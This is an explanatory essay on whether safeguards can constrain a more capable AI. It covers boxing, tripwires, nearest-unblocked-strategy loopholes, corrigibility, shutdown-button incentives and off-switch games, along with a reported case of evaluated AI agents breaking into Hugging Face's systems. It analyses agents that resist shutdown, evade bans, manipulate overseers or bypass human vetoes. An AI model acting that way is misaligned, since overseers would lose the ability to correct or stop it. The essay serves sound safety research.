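# Can safeguards constrain a more intelligent agent? What theory, human rule-breaking and AI behaviour show

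## The question, and the comparison with people who break safety rules

The control problem in AI safety research is how people can keep an AI system from doing harm once it is more capable than they are. Developers already rely on safeguards, such as barriers, rules, monitors and trained dispositions. A safeguard is anything people put in place to keep an agent from doing harm, and an agent is any person or system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Researchers disagree about whether any safeguard can hold against an agent more capable than the people who set it up. One reason for doubt is that people break safety rules they know and accept.

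Many drivers text at the wheel even though they know it is dangerous and support the law against it. In the AAA Foundation's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026), a survey of 2,699 licensed drivers in the United States, 93% called texting or emailing while driving very or extremely dangerous, and 28% reported doing it. Even if the other 7% had all texted, at least 21% of the sample must have done something they considered very dangerous. Turnbull (2023), writing in *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, reported that in an earlier edition of the survey, 80% of drivers supported laws against using a hand-held phone at the wheel and 27% admitted texting, so at least 7% supported such a law and did what it forbids. Both results depend on what drivers were willing to admit.

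### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises, the argument from cases like hers runs as follows.

1. People know many safety rules.
2. They often break rules that they know, including rules they agree with.
3. So knowing a rule does not suffice for obeying it.
4. So an AI model that can recite its rules may still break them.
5. A more capable model has more ways of breaking them, some of which its makers will not have foreseen.

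Little evidence is needed to show that people know many safety rules, but showing how often they break them takes evidence from other settings as well as driving. One driver who knows the rule against texting, agrees with it and texts anyway is enough to show that knowing a rule does not guarantee that a person will obey it.

The argument depends mostly on the step from people to AI models, and the word "may" in that step has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, nothing guarantees that a model which can state a rule will act on it. This is hard to deny, because stating a rule and following it are different tasks. On the strong reading, models do break rules they can state, and often enough to matter. Only observation of models could show that. The driver who texts is poor evidence for it, because she texts out of habit, boredom or worry about who is writing. If a model breaks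 rules, the causes will be different, and the most obvious place to look for them is its training.

A more capable model has more options, almost by definition. That doesn't mean it will use them to break its rules, and greater ability could also make it better at following complicated ones. In an AAA Foundation survey, drivers who rated their own skill higher were more likely to report several risky behaviours, including driving 15 mph over the freeway limit and running a red light when they could have stopped safely. This is suggestive, but the survey measured what drivers thought of their skill, and 61% thought they were more skilful than other drivers, so the result may reflect overconfidence rather than ability.

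### Errors, violations and the ways a rule can fail

A driver who misses a speed-limit sign and speeds has made an error, an unintended departure from the rule. If she reads the sign and speeds anyway, she has committed a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule she knows. The argument above concerns violations, so examples of human error don't support it, however many there are. A larger sign would help prevent the error but would do little to prevent the violation. Greater capability should make errors rarer, but it gives no reason to expect fewer violations, because a more capable agent can commit them more easily and hide them better.

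The distinction needs care when applied to an AI model, because the model's own account of what it intended may be inaccurate. A workable test is whether the model can state the rule, recognises that it applies to the case, could have complied, and still broke it. If one of the first three conditions is missing, the rule failed because the agent did not know it, did not know that it applied, or could not follow it. If all four hold, the rule failed because it did not motivate the agent to comply.

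Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, can fail in each of these ways. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of a series of essays on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the legal scholar John Danaher argues that "harm" is vague and that a drafter who adds one exception has not foreseen the next odd case, so a robot that knows the words may still not know what they require. The clause about inaction is a worse problem, because people come to harm all the time and no robot could prevent all of it by ordinary means. Danaher imagines a superintelligent robot that decides the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. Even a clear and feasible version of the law would rest on assumptions that *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues,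 2016) regards as flawed: that programmers are willing and able to build such laws into their machines, and that the machines cannot get beyond the laws by themselves. The texting driver bears on the last assumption, because she knows the rule and could keep it but is not motivated enough to do so.

However, Danaher says that every moral rule he knows of has counterexamples, cases in which following it to the letter would mean doing something terrible, such as killing one patient to supply organs for five others. People usually recoil from such results because they share intuitions that the rule leaves out. If he is right, some human rule-breaking protects others, and a machine that always followed its rules could be dangerous as a result.

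### What "more intelligent" means

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for the extreme case, an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues. For systems that people can study now, a narrower definition is more useful, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it is more capable at a particular task. An overseer is the person or system that checks an agent's work and can stop it, and the capability gap is how much more capable the agent is than its overseer at that task. The same model can be far more capable than its overseer at one task and less capable at another.

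A large gap in ability need not cause trouble. By 2016, as Alfonseca and colleagues noted, machines could beat the best human players at chess, checkers, *Jeopardy!* and certain kinds of poker, but nobody needed to contain a chess program. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the simplest example, a tic-tac-toe program that is fully controllable because people can check its source code line by line. A gap matters when it is in the tasks a safeguard depends on. For example, an agent skilled at finding software flaws threatens a network barrier, and one skilled at persuasion threatens a human gatekeeper.

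Some AI systems now do specialist work of that kind. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into a technology company is work for skilled human intruders. The episode is weak evidence of how the same agents would compare with a specialist at other tasks, such as persuading a guard or judging a legal risk.

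### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the methods for controlling a more capable system into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Bostrom argues that developers must put their chosen methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to stop them from doing so.

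Danaher describes methods of capability control in a companion essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing cuts the system off from the world. Its makers might remove robotic arms and put the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, since a computer could generate such signals by moving electrons in its processors. They might also restrict the system to answering typed questions with "yes" or "no". Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because someone still has to read the answers, and a clever system may manipulate its reader. Stunting limits the system through slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. Too much stunting makes the system useless, but with too little it may overcome the handicap, perhaps by inferring more from its data than anyone realised was possible. Tripwires shut a project down when detectors pick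 up an attempt to break out, a sudden new ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. Bostrom also worries that if tripwires keep interrupting the developers' work, the developers may grow impatient and undermine them, a failing they would share with the texting driver.

Incentive methods leave the system's goals alone and arrange matters so that cooperating serves them. In Bostrom's most developed version, an AI values only certain secret strings of numbers, which its makers generated in advance and store securely. The first string gives it 99% of all the utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) that it could ever have, the next gives 99% of what is left, and so on. The AI will cooperate if it always believes that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and that cooperation carries less than 1%. Disobeying could gain it almost nothing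 to offset the added risk, because everything beyond the next string is worth only 1% of the remaining utility, and a cooperating AI can expect to collect most of that too. Bostrom is not sure that the scheme would work. The AI might come to distrust the people who hold the strings, or fear that someone will replace them, and take dangerous precautions. Those people might be unable to tell whether its work had earned the reward. The scheme also depends entirely on what the AI values, which is why Danaher finds that it overlaps with motivation selection.

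Motivation selection has four forms in Bostrom's scheme:

- Direct specification writes the right rules or goals into the system, as Asimov's laws were supposed to do.
- Domesticity gives it modest aims within a narrow setting. The standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions, though even that, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concede, presents considerable challenges. An oracle that wants its answers to be correct has a use for more computing power, and so a motive to acquire it.
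- Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for working out its own standards, for instance by asking what people would want if they had thought about the matter long and hard. A small mistake in the procedure could have very large effects.
- Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already decent, most obviously a human one, and makes it more intelligent. The process might magnify its faults or corrupt it.

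The safeguards on today's AI models fit this division fairly well. External limits, such as locked doors, missing permissions and network barriers, work regardless of the agent's goals, so they belong to capability control. Trained-in rules, which training has made part of how a model chooses its actions, belong to motivation selection. They resemble direct specification in that developers can write them down, but training gives developers less certainty than programming would about what the model has learned. Human oversight can involve both kinds of control. An overseer who cuts the power limits what the system can do. If the prospect of a shutdown changes the system's choices, oversight is acting as an incentive, which works only if the system prefers to avoid being shut down. If the overseer's corrections are used in further training, they shape the system's goals. In the driver's case,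 a phone that locks itself in a moving car is an external limit, her conscience is a trained-in rule, and the police officer at the junction is the overseer.

Some of Bostrom's readers think he overstates the difficulty. A reading guide to his chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people disliked, and who saw no case so far in which an AI's creators had regretted one of its decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face has made that last remark out of date, but it doesn't affect Kelly's main point that people can change software. Clegg's proposal is sound for a machine in one building, but large AI systems now often run across many machines in several places, and shutting them all down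 at once takes coordination. The guide also warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a dangerous system, and that someone less careful may meanwhile build an unrestricted one.

### Where researchers disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the most pessimistic answer when he told SciTechDaily that "Less intelligent agents (people) can't permanently control more intelligent agents (ASIs)", meaning artificial superintelligences. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the research organisation RAND, propose instead that limits can hold if engineers base them on mathematics and physics, which also constrain a superintelligence.

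These positions are closer than they look, and much of the disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer theirs as a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defence is possible. They would accept safeguards that delay an attacker and make detection more likely. Yampolskiy grants that partial control may be possible in some situations but thinks it insufficient in most. Where human survival is at stake, he counts anything short of complete safety as failure.

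Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Nate Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), argue that a limit will last only if the agent itself has reason to accept it.

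## Why a prohibition may fail, and when an agent would accept correction

Much of the case for the view Russell and Soares share comes from asking what happens when designers forbid a goal-directed agent from doing something but leave its goal unchanged.

### Blocking one plan at a time

A goal-directed agent picks the available plan that scores highest by its goal. If its designers dislike that plan, they can ban it or penalise it enough that the agent won't choose it. The agent then picks the best remaining plan, which is often similar to the banned one because whatever made the banned plan score well tends to make similar plans score well too. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is named for the plan most like a forbidden one that the prohibition fails to cover.

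Suppose an agent has four plans, which score 100, 97, 95 and 60 on its goal, and only the plan worth 60 is harmless. With no bans, it carries out the plan worth 100. If the designers ban that plan, the agent switches to the one worth 97, so it loses 3 points and people may be no safer. After a second ban, it loses 2 more points and switches to another harmful plan. A third ban leaves only the harmless plan, which scores 35 points lower. The designers now depend on a rule that the agent could gain up to 35 points by evading.

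Then the agent becomes more capable and finds a new harmful plan worth 80. This plan is worth less than any banned plan but more than the harmless plan, which is worth 60, so the agent switches to it and the designers need a fourth ban. Had the new plan been harmless, the extra ability would have done no damage. How much harm greater ability causes therefore depends on how many of the new plans worth more than 60 are harmful, which the example doesn't show. Penalties that are too small fail even without new plans. Taking 10 points off each of the original harmful plans leaves them at 90, 87 and 85, all still above 60. Regulators face the same problem when a fine is smaller than the profit from breaking the rule.

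Arbital gives a longer example of the same kind. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it organises files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise a list of drugs, it plans to invent one that is not on the list. They forbid it to drug people by force, and it considers building a separate machine to do the drugging, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. Each patch works until the AI's next gain in ability. Eventually the AI can stop anyone from editing its goal, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. The early patches work only because the example assumes that the AI cannot yet deceive its programmers or prevent them from changing it.

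Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions. First, the agent must search for plans by their consequences, so that if one is blocked it can find another with the same effect. Second, the setting must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square has the same effect, but nobody can check every molecule that might act like heroin. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly. Most safety rules for the real world meet the second and third conditions. It is more doubtful whether present AI models meet the first, and the replies to the argument mostly concern that condition.

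At least one early program behaved this way. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as the tenders, then swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers rewrote the rules for 1982 to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of the new designs had a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet. A wargame has a precise score and many detailed rules, so this is an unusually favourable example for the argument.

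In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, an online discussion from 2011, a contributor imagines two businessmen in a country that taxes half their income. One wants only money and treats the tax as a constraint, so he finds a legal shelter for his income. The other is glad to pay because the tax helps his country, so he never looks for a shelter. Both obey the law, but only the second does what the government hoped for. The contributor also imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with a limit of 10,000 a day. It could get around the limit by building other machines without one, or by making giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones.

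### Knowing what a rule is for

A more capable agent will probably understand the purpose of a ban, since an agent that can think of a dozen substitutes for heroin can also work out that its programmers object to drugging people. But understanding the purpose won't by itself stop the agent from looking for ways round the ban, because it chooses plans according to its goal, not according to what it knows its designers want. In the example with four plans, the agent may know that its designers would hate the three that score highest. Unless its goal gives weight to what they would hate, those plans still score 100, 97 and 95, and the agent will mainly use what it knows to predict which plans the designers will try to stop.

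Telling the agent to do what its designers mean works only if it already has a goal that refers to what they mean. The designers have to give it that goal while it is still too limited to work out their meaning for itself. A later, wiser version could rewrite its own goal to match their intentions, but it would decide whether to do so by its existing goal, which gives it no reason to. The texting driver is a milder case, because she cares about the purpose of the rule, though for the moment she cares more about her message.

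Present language models only partly fit this picture. Nobody writes a goal into them as a formula. Training on human text and feedback shapes their behaviour as well as their knowledge, and they usually carry out an instruction as its author intended. But a model that can explain a rule may still not follow it, so some critics go too far when they conclude that the old worry about a machine that knows what people want but doesn't care has little to do with such systems. They are right that the worry cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in this way.

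### Replies to the argument

In the comments on Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts the reasoning but doubts that it describes anything people will build. He thinks a system that maximises a fixed goal, with ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions, is "totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers to look for another design instead of patching that one. He had in mind agents that choose the actions their overseer would approve of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, replied that such agents would probably turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options once somebody worked out their design in detail. If he is right, they would maximise the overseer's approval instead of a score, and the danger would come from plans that win approval without deserving it. The two disagree less about the logic than about what advanced systems will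 be like, which neither could show.

Another reply is that an agent can learn the general lesson of its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and gets a new ban each time. A child in the same position would soon understand that no vase should be broken. A robot that looked for what its bans had in common could reach the same rule, and modern neural networks do often generalise well to new cases. But several lessons may fit the same patches, such as "don't break vases" and "don't break vases when the owner will find out". More examples can separate these two only if the owner learns about some of the hidden breakages. A system that picks the simplest lesson will be safe where that lesson is the intended one, as it probably is with vases, but it may go wrong where the simplest account of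 its training is that people reward whatever pleases them.

Some contributors to the 2011 discussion suggested building the limit into the goal. An agent that values every paperclip in existence but is allowed to make only ten a day has a reason to evade the limit. An agent that earns one point for each paperclip it makes, up to ten a day, gains nothing from making an eleventh. But the same contributors noticed that other motives for evasion remain. The agent might use enormous resources to check that it had made ten, or to protect its future output from anyone who might interfere.

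A more optimistic view is that constraints can work even if every list of them has loopholes, because a loophole also has to be usable. Each added constraint may make the remaining harmful plans harder to carry out. Suppose the harmful plan worth 95 is worth nothing if it fails. Once its chance of success drops below about 63%, it is worth less on average than the harmless plan worth 60, and a goal-directed agent will choose the harmless one. Designers therefore only have to make harm worse than the alternative by the agent's own reckoning, not impossible. Deadlines, spending limits and caps on the goal all help. For example, an agent that must finish its paperclips within a month, for under $10,000, would gain little from a plan that takes twenty years.

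This seems to be the best reply for agents of moderate ability, but it weakens as ability grows. A more capable agent raises its chance of success again, perhaps above 63%. Constraints devised by the same people are also likely to share weaknesses. If two walls each stop half of all attackers and fail independently, only a quarter get through both, but if one kind of ladder gets over either wall, the second wall adds nothing. Tight constraints also make an agent less useful, since one that can consider only the next month is of limited use for planning a decade. Arbital's own advice is to list what the agent may do and forbid the rest, which protects against harmful plans that nobody has thought of but also rules out the good ones.

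### Corrigibility

Since designers can't foresee every bad plan, they might aim instead for an agent that lets them correct their mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And when it modifies itself or builds other systems, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a "universally neutral" target because developers can aim for it without first specifying everything that people value.

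A goal-directed agent is not corrigible (open to correction) by default. If its programmers propose to change the quantity it maximises, it can predict that less of the original quantity will result. This gives it a reason to resist, even if it knows that they never meant to give it that goal. Penalties for deceiving the programmers don't remove this reason. An agent that gains from their false beliefs will look for ways to produce them that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that searches for such ways, even if its makers expect the search to fail. They compare adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

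They study a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. They want a goal that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and leads it to build only successors that also obey the button. Unless the button is pressed, the agent should do its normal task. The obvious approach is to give shutdown its own value, but that value is hard to choose.

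Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent can expect 5 by doing nothing. Interfering with the button might lower the value of normal operation to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. That yields 8.1, so the agent interferes. If shutdown is worth 20, doing nothing yields 15. An action that lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90% yields 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutdown is worth 10, the same as normal operation, the agent takes neither action, because both yield less than the 10 it gets by doing nothing.

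The values will not stay equal on their own, because the agent's prospects change as it works. Utility indifference, a technique Stuart Armstrong devised, keeps them equal by compensating the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the utility it could have expected without the press. Soares and colleagues prove that in their model such an agent shuts down on command and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up any utility to stay controllable. If it were writing software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone pressed the button.

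The compensation also gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down whenever its luck is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it can expect 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value without a press is then 10, so the agent also receives 10 on tails, as compensation for the press. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known proposal met all their requirements.

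They also saw little promise in making the agent unsure of its goal. In their example, an agent must maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown if it treats the human's decision as evidence about what it should be doing. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to her is U. She can tell whether the plan is good, but she can't give the robot a full description of her preferences. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for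 her to allow it or press the off switch.

If the robot acts without asking, it can expect E[U], the average of U over everything it thinks possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a human who never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure which.

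The result depends on the link between her decision and the value of the plan. If the robot were switched off at random, it would learn nothing by waiting, and it would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Let U be either +10 or −20. A robot that is 60% sure of +10 can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from acting, so its best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off for 0. It can expect 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e from deferring, which is better than switching off until e reaches about 43%. A robot that is 95% sure can expect 8.5 from acting and 9.5 − 10.5e from deferring, so deferring is better only until e reaches about 9.5%. The table adds two more levels of confidence.

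| Robot's confidence that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of switching off | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring is best until the human errs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | about 43% of cases |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | about 33% of cases |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | about 9.5% of cases |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | about 2% of cases |

The surer the robot is that its plan is good, the less human error it will tolerate before it stops deferring. When that happens, the robot that is 60% sure switches itself off, which is a nuisance but does no harm, while the robot that is 95% sure goes ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt will defer only to a human who makes no mistakes.

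The robot's reason to bypass a human overseer also depends on which kind of mistake she makes. If the robot is 95% confident that its plan is good, it would lose 9.5 points on average with an overseer who stopped every good plan, and 1 point with one who allowed every bad plan. A confident robot therefore has most reason to bypass an overseer who stops too many good plans. It would lose nothing by asking one who never stopped a good plan, however many bad ones she allowed. This is awkward for safety, because an overseer who is unsure about a powerful system should be quick to stop it.

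Equal error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less often when more is at stake. She allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to her and a larger β means she is less reliable. With β at 10, she wrongly stops a plan worth +10 about 27% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −20 about 12% of the time. If the robot is 60% confident that its plan is the good one, deferring to her is worth about 3.4, so it waits. At 95% confidence, deferring is worth about 6.8 and acting is worth 8.5, so it goes ahead.

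As the capability gap grows, an agent will probably have less reason to accept correction. It will have less doubt about what people want as it gets better at learning this, and its overseer will make more mistakes as she judges work she doesn't understand. This may be fine if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it will treat a competent overseer like the toddler.

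Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent as doubtful as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that had more doubt than the evidence warranted deferred more readily but produced less value for its user. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a highly capable agent would.

### What later work adds

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for an agent to defer to a human. The agent's uncertainty must match the evidence, it must regard the human's decisions as reasonably rational, and it must have no other way of getting the information those decisions provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised the third condition, noting that if a robot can learn about the human's preferences elsewhere, it may do best to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

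Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, developed this into the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it has learned the right values by then, people may not need the switch. The risk is that its starting assumptions excluded the right values, so it can never learn them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and willing to learn more about it, but it has never considered that people might not want the paperclips. Ryan Carey's research, as *The Veto Variable* reports it, supports this worry by showing that an agent with mistaken assumptions about the human's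 values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework that was supposed to prevent this.

People and agents may also know different things. A human who judges perfectly on what she can see may still stop a good plan because she hasn't seen something the agent has. This affects the agent's calculation in the same way as a human mistake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) covers a version of the game in which the human and the agent observe different things, and argues that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility there. Part of the construction tests whether the off switch still works, meaning that if the agent waits and the human orders it to stop, it does shut down. The guarantee applies to agents that have those utilities, so developers would still have to find a way to train agents to have them.

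The off-switch result has a similar gap because it assumes an agent that is already trying to do what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an agent a difficult open problem, and proposes a method that can convert any goal into one that leads the agent to accept correction. The method is meant to satisfy four of the five requirements for the shutdown button directly, and an extension covers the requirement about new agents.

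Elliott Thornley's proposal, which *The Veto Variable* also describes, does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goal. His agent has incomplete preferences: for some pairs of outcomes, it neither prefers one nor regards them as exactly equal in value. In particular, it has no preference between running for longer and running for less time, so it would have no reason to disable its off switch to run longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty, in a game where the robot can also block its own shutdown or cause it. The robot's objective in that game is still to satisfy human preferences.

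Obeying a shutdown button may not be enough if the agent can influence the person who presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. They also want the agent to keep the overseer informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help, and to ensure that shutting down does no harm. An agent that stopped on command but had hidden every reason for giving the command would not meet these requirements. Experimenters have begun to test whether AI models accept shutdown, but a model that complies in a test may have none of the motives these theories describe.

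### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long series of decisions. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a control layer. At each step, the layer chooses whether to "play", which lets the agent act alone, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust or to oversee. She can change the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately give her no override when the layer plays, so that they can study agents that work too independently for anyone to step in by force.

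Their main theorem gives two conditions under which any switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent does not leave the human worse off. The first is that the two are playing a potential game, in which a single shared quantity rises or falls by exactly as much as either player's payoff when that player alone changes its behaviour. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The easiest way to satisfy both is to give the two players identical rewards, but the theorem is then nearly trivial, since anything that raises one player's reward raises the other's by the same amount.

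The guarantee weakens when the rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ at each step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40 points, or 400 times the departure allowed at a single step. Actual losses may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound does not guarantee that a small mismatch at each step will cause only a small loss over a long task.

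Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava across its usual route in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, and she could correct the agent only by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the two players cut their interventions from about half of all steps to 28%. The human was much less skilled than the agent, but her oversight was useful here because she could recognise lava.

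They then built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a payment service. In one, the user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. The control layer learned to ask at risky points like this one, and safety violations fell. A language model played the part of the human, so the test provides little evidence of how tired or hurried people would perform.

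In both tests, the shared reward penalised unsafe actions that the designers had identified in advance. A harmful action missing from their list would carry no penalty, so the agent could take it without asking. This is the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy again. The human also cannot override the agent when it acts without asking, so people would need an external limit to stop an agent that does not share the reward.

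## What mathematics and physics say about containing a more capable agent

If an agent won't accept correction, people have to rely on external limits. One such limit is a checkpoint that examines each program before it runs and blocks the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checkpoint can classify every program correctly. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible, but this conclusion is easy to misread.

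### Why no general test for harm exists

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell from a program and its input whether the program will ever stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because one that is still going after a year may stop the next day or never. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so anyone who could tell whether the program stops would know whether he was right.

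In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If a program H could always do this correctly, a programmer could use it to write another program, C. C takes a program's code as input and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. C then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stopping if H predicts that it runs forever. When C is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts C will do. H is therefore wrong about C, so no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

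Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would do the same impossible job:

1. Suppose a test called Harm can take any program and input and always say correctly, in a finite time, whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I, where someone wants to know whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an action that harms people.
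4. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops, and otherwise does nothing to anyone.
5. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

We only need to submit the new program to the test, not run it. If T is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a perfect test for harm would settle the conjecture without any number theory.

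Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would need the test that the theorem rules out. They add that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because by Rice's theorem no general method can decide whether a program has a given behavioural property if some programs have it and others don't.

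### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to any machine that can run any program, however capable it is. A phone qualifies if one ignores the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who follows instructions strictly is in effect such a machine too. They also point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, because learning machines are hard to predict. They may be right, but that is a judgement about learning machines and not part of the theorem.

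The theorem also concerns a single method that must work for all programs, so people may still settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. In 2021 they described the five-state case as unsolved, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run forever. Three years later an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it with a computer-checked proof. Such cases get harder very quickly as the machines grow. The best six-state machine known in 2010 ran for more than 10^36534 steps, and any AI model is vastly larger than that machine.

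Choosing one program doesn't avoid the problem if, like many AI agents, that program can run any program its input contains. A test that covers all its possible inputs must then cover all programs. Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle, but this doesn't help much. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that checking a finite computer exhaustively would take a much bigger one.

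A better option is to accept a test that errs in only one direction. A checkpoint that lets a program through only when it has proved the program harmless will never pass a harmful one. It will also block some harmless programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe, and the theorem implies that no improvement could remove all these false alarms.

The journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper allows for a different compromise, a test whose error rate can be made as small as one likes but never zero. This seems reasonable for ordinary software but is less reassuring when a capable agent writes the programs. An error rate is an average, and an agent that wants approval for something harmful won't choose its programs at random. If the test is wrong about one program in a million, the protection it gives depends on how hard that program is to find.

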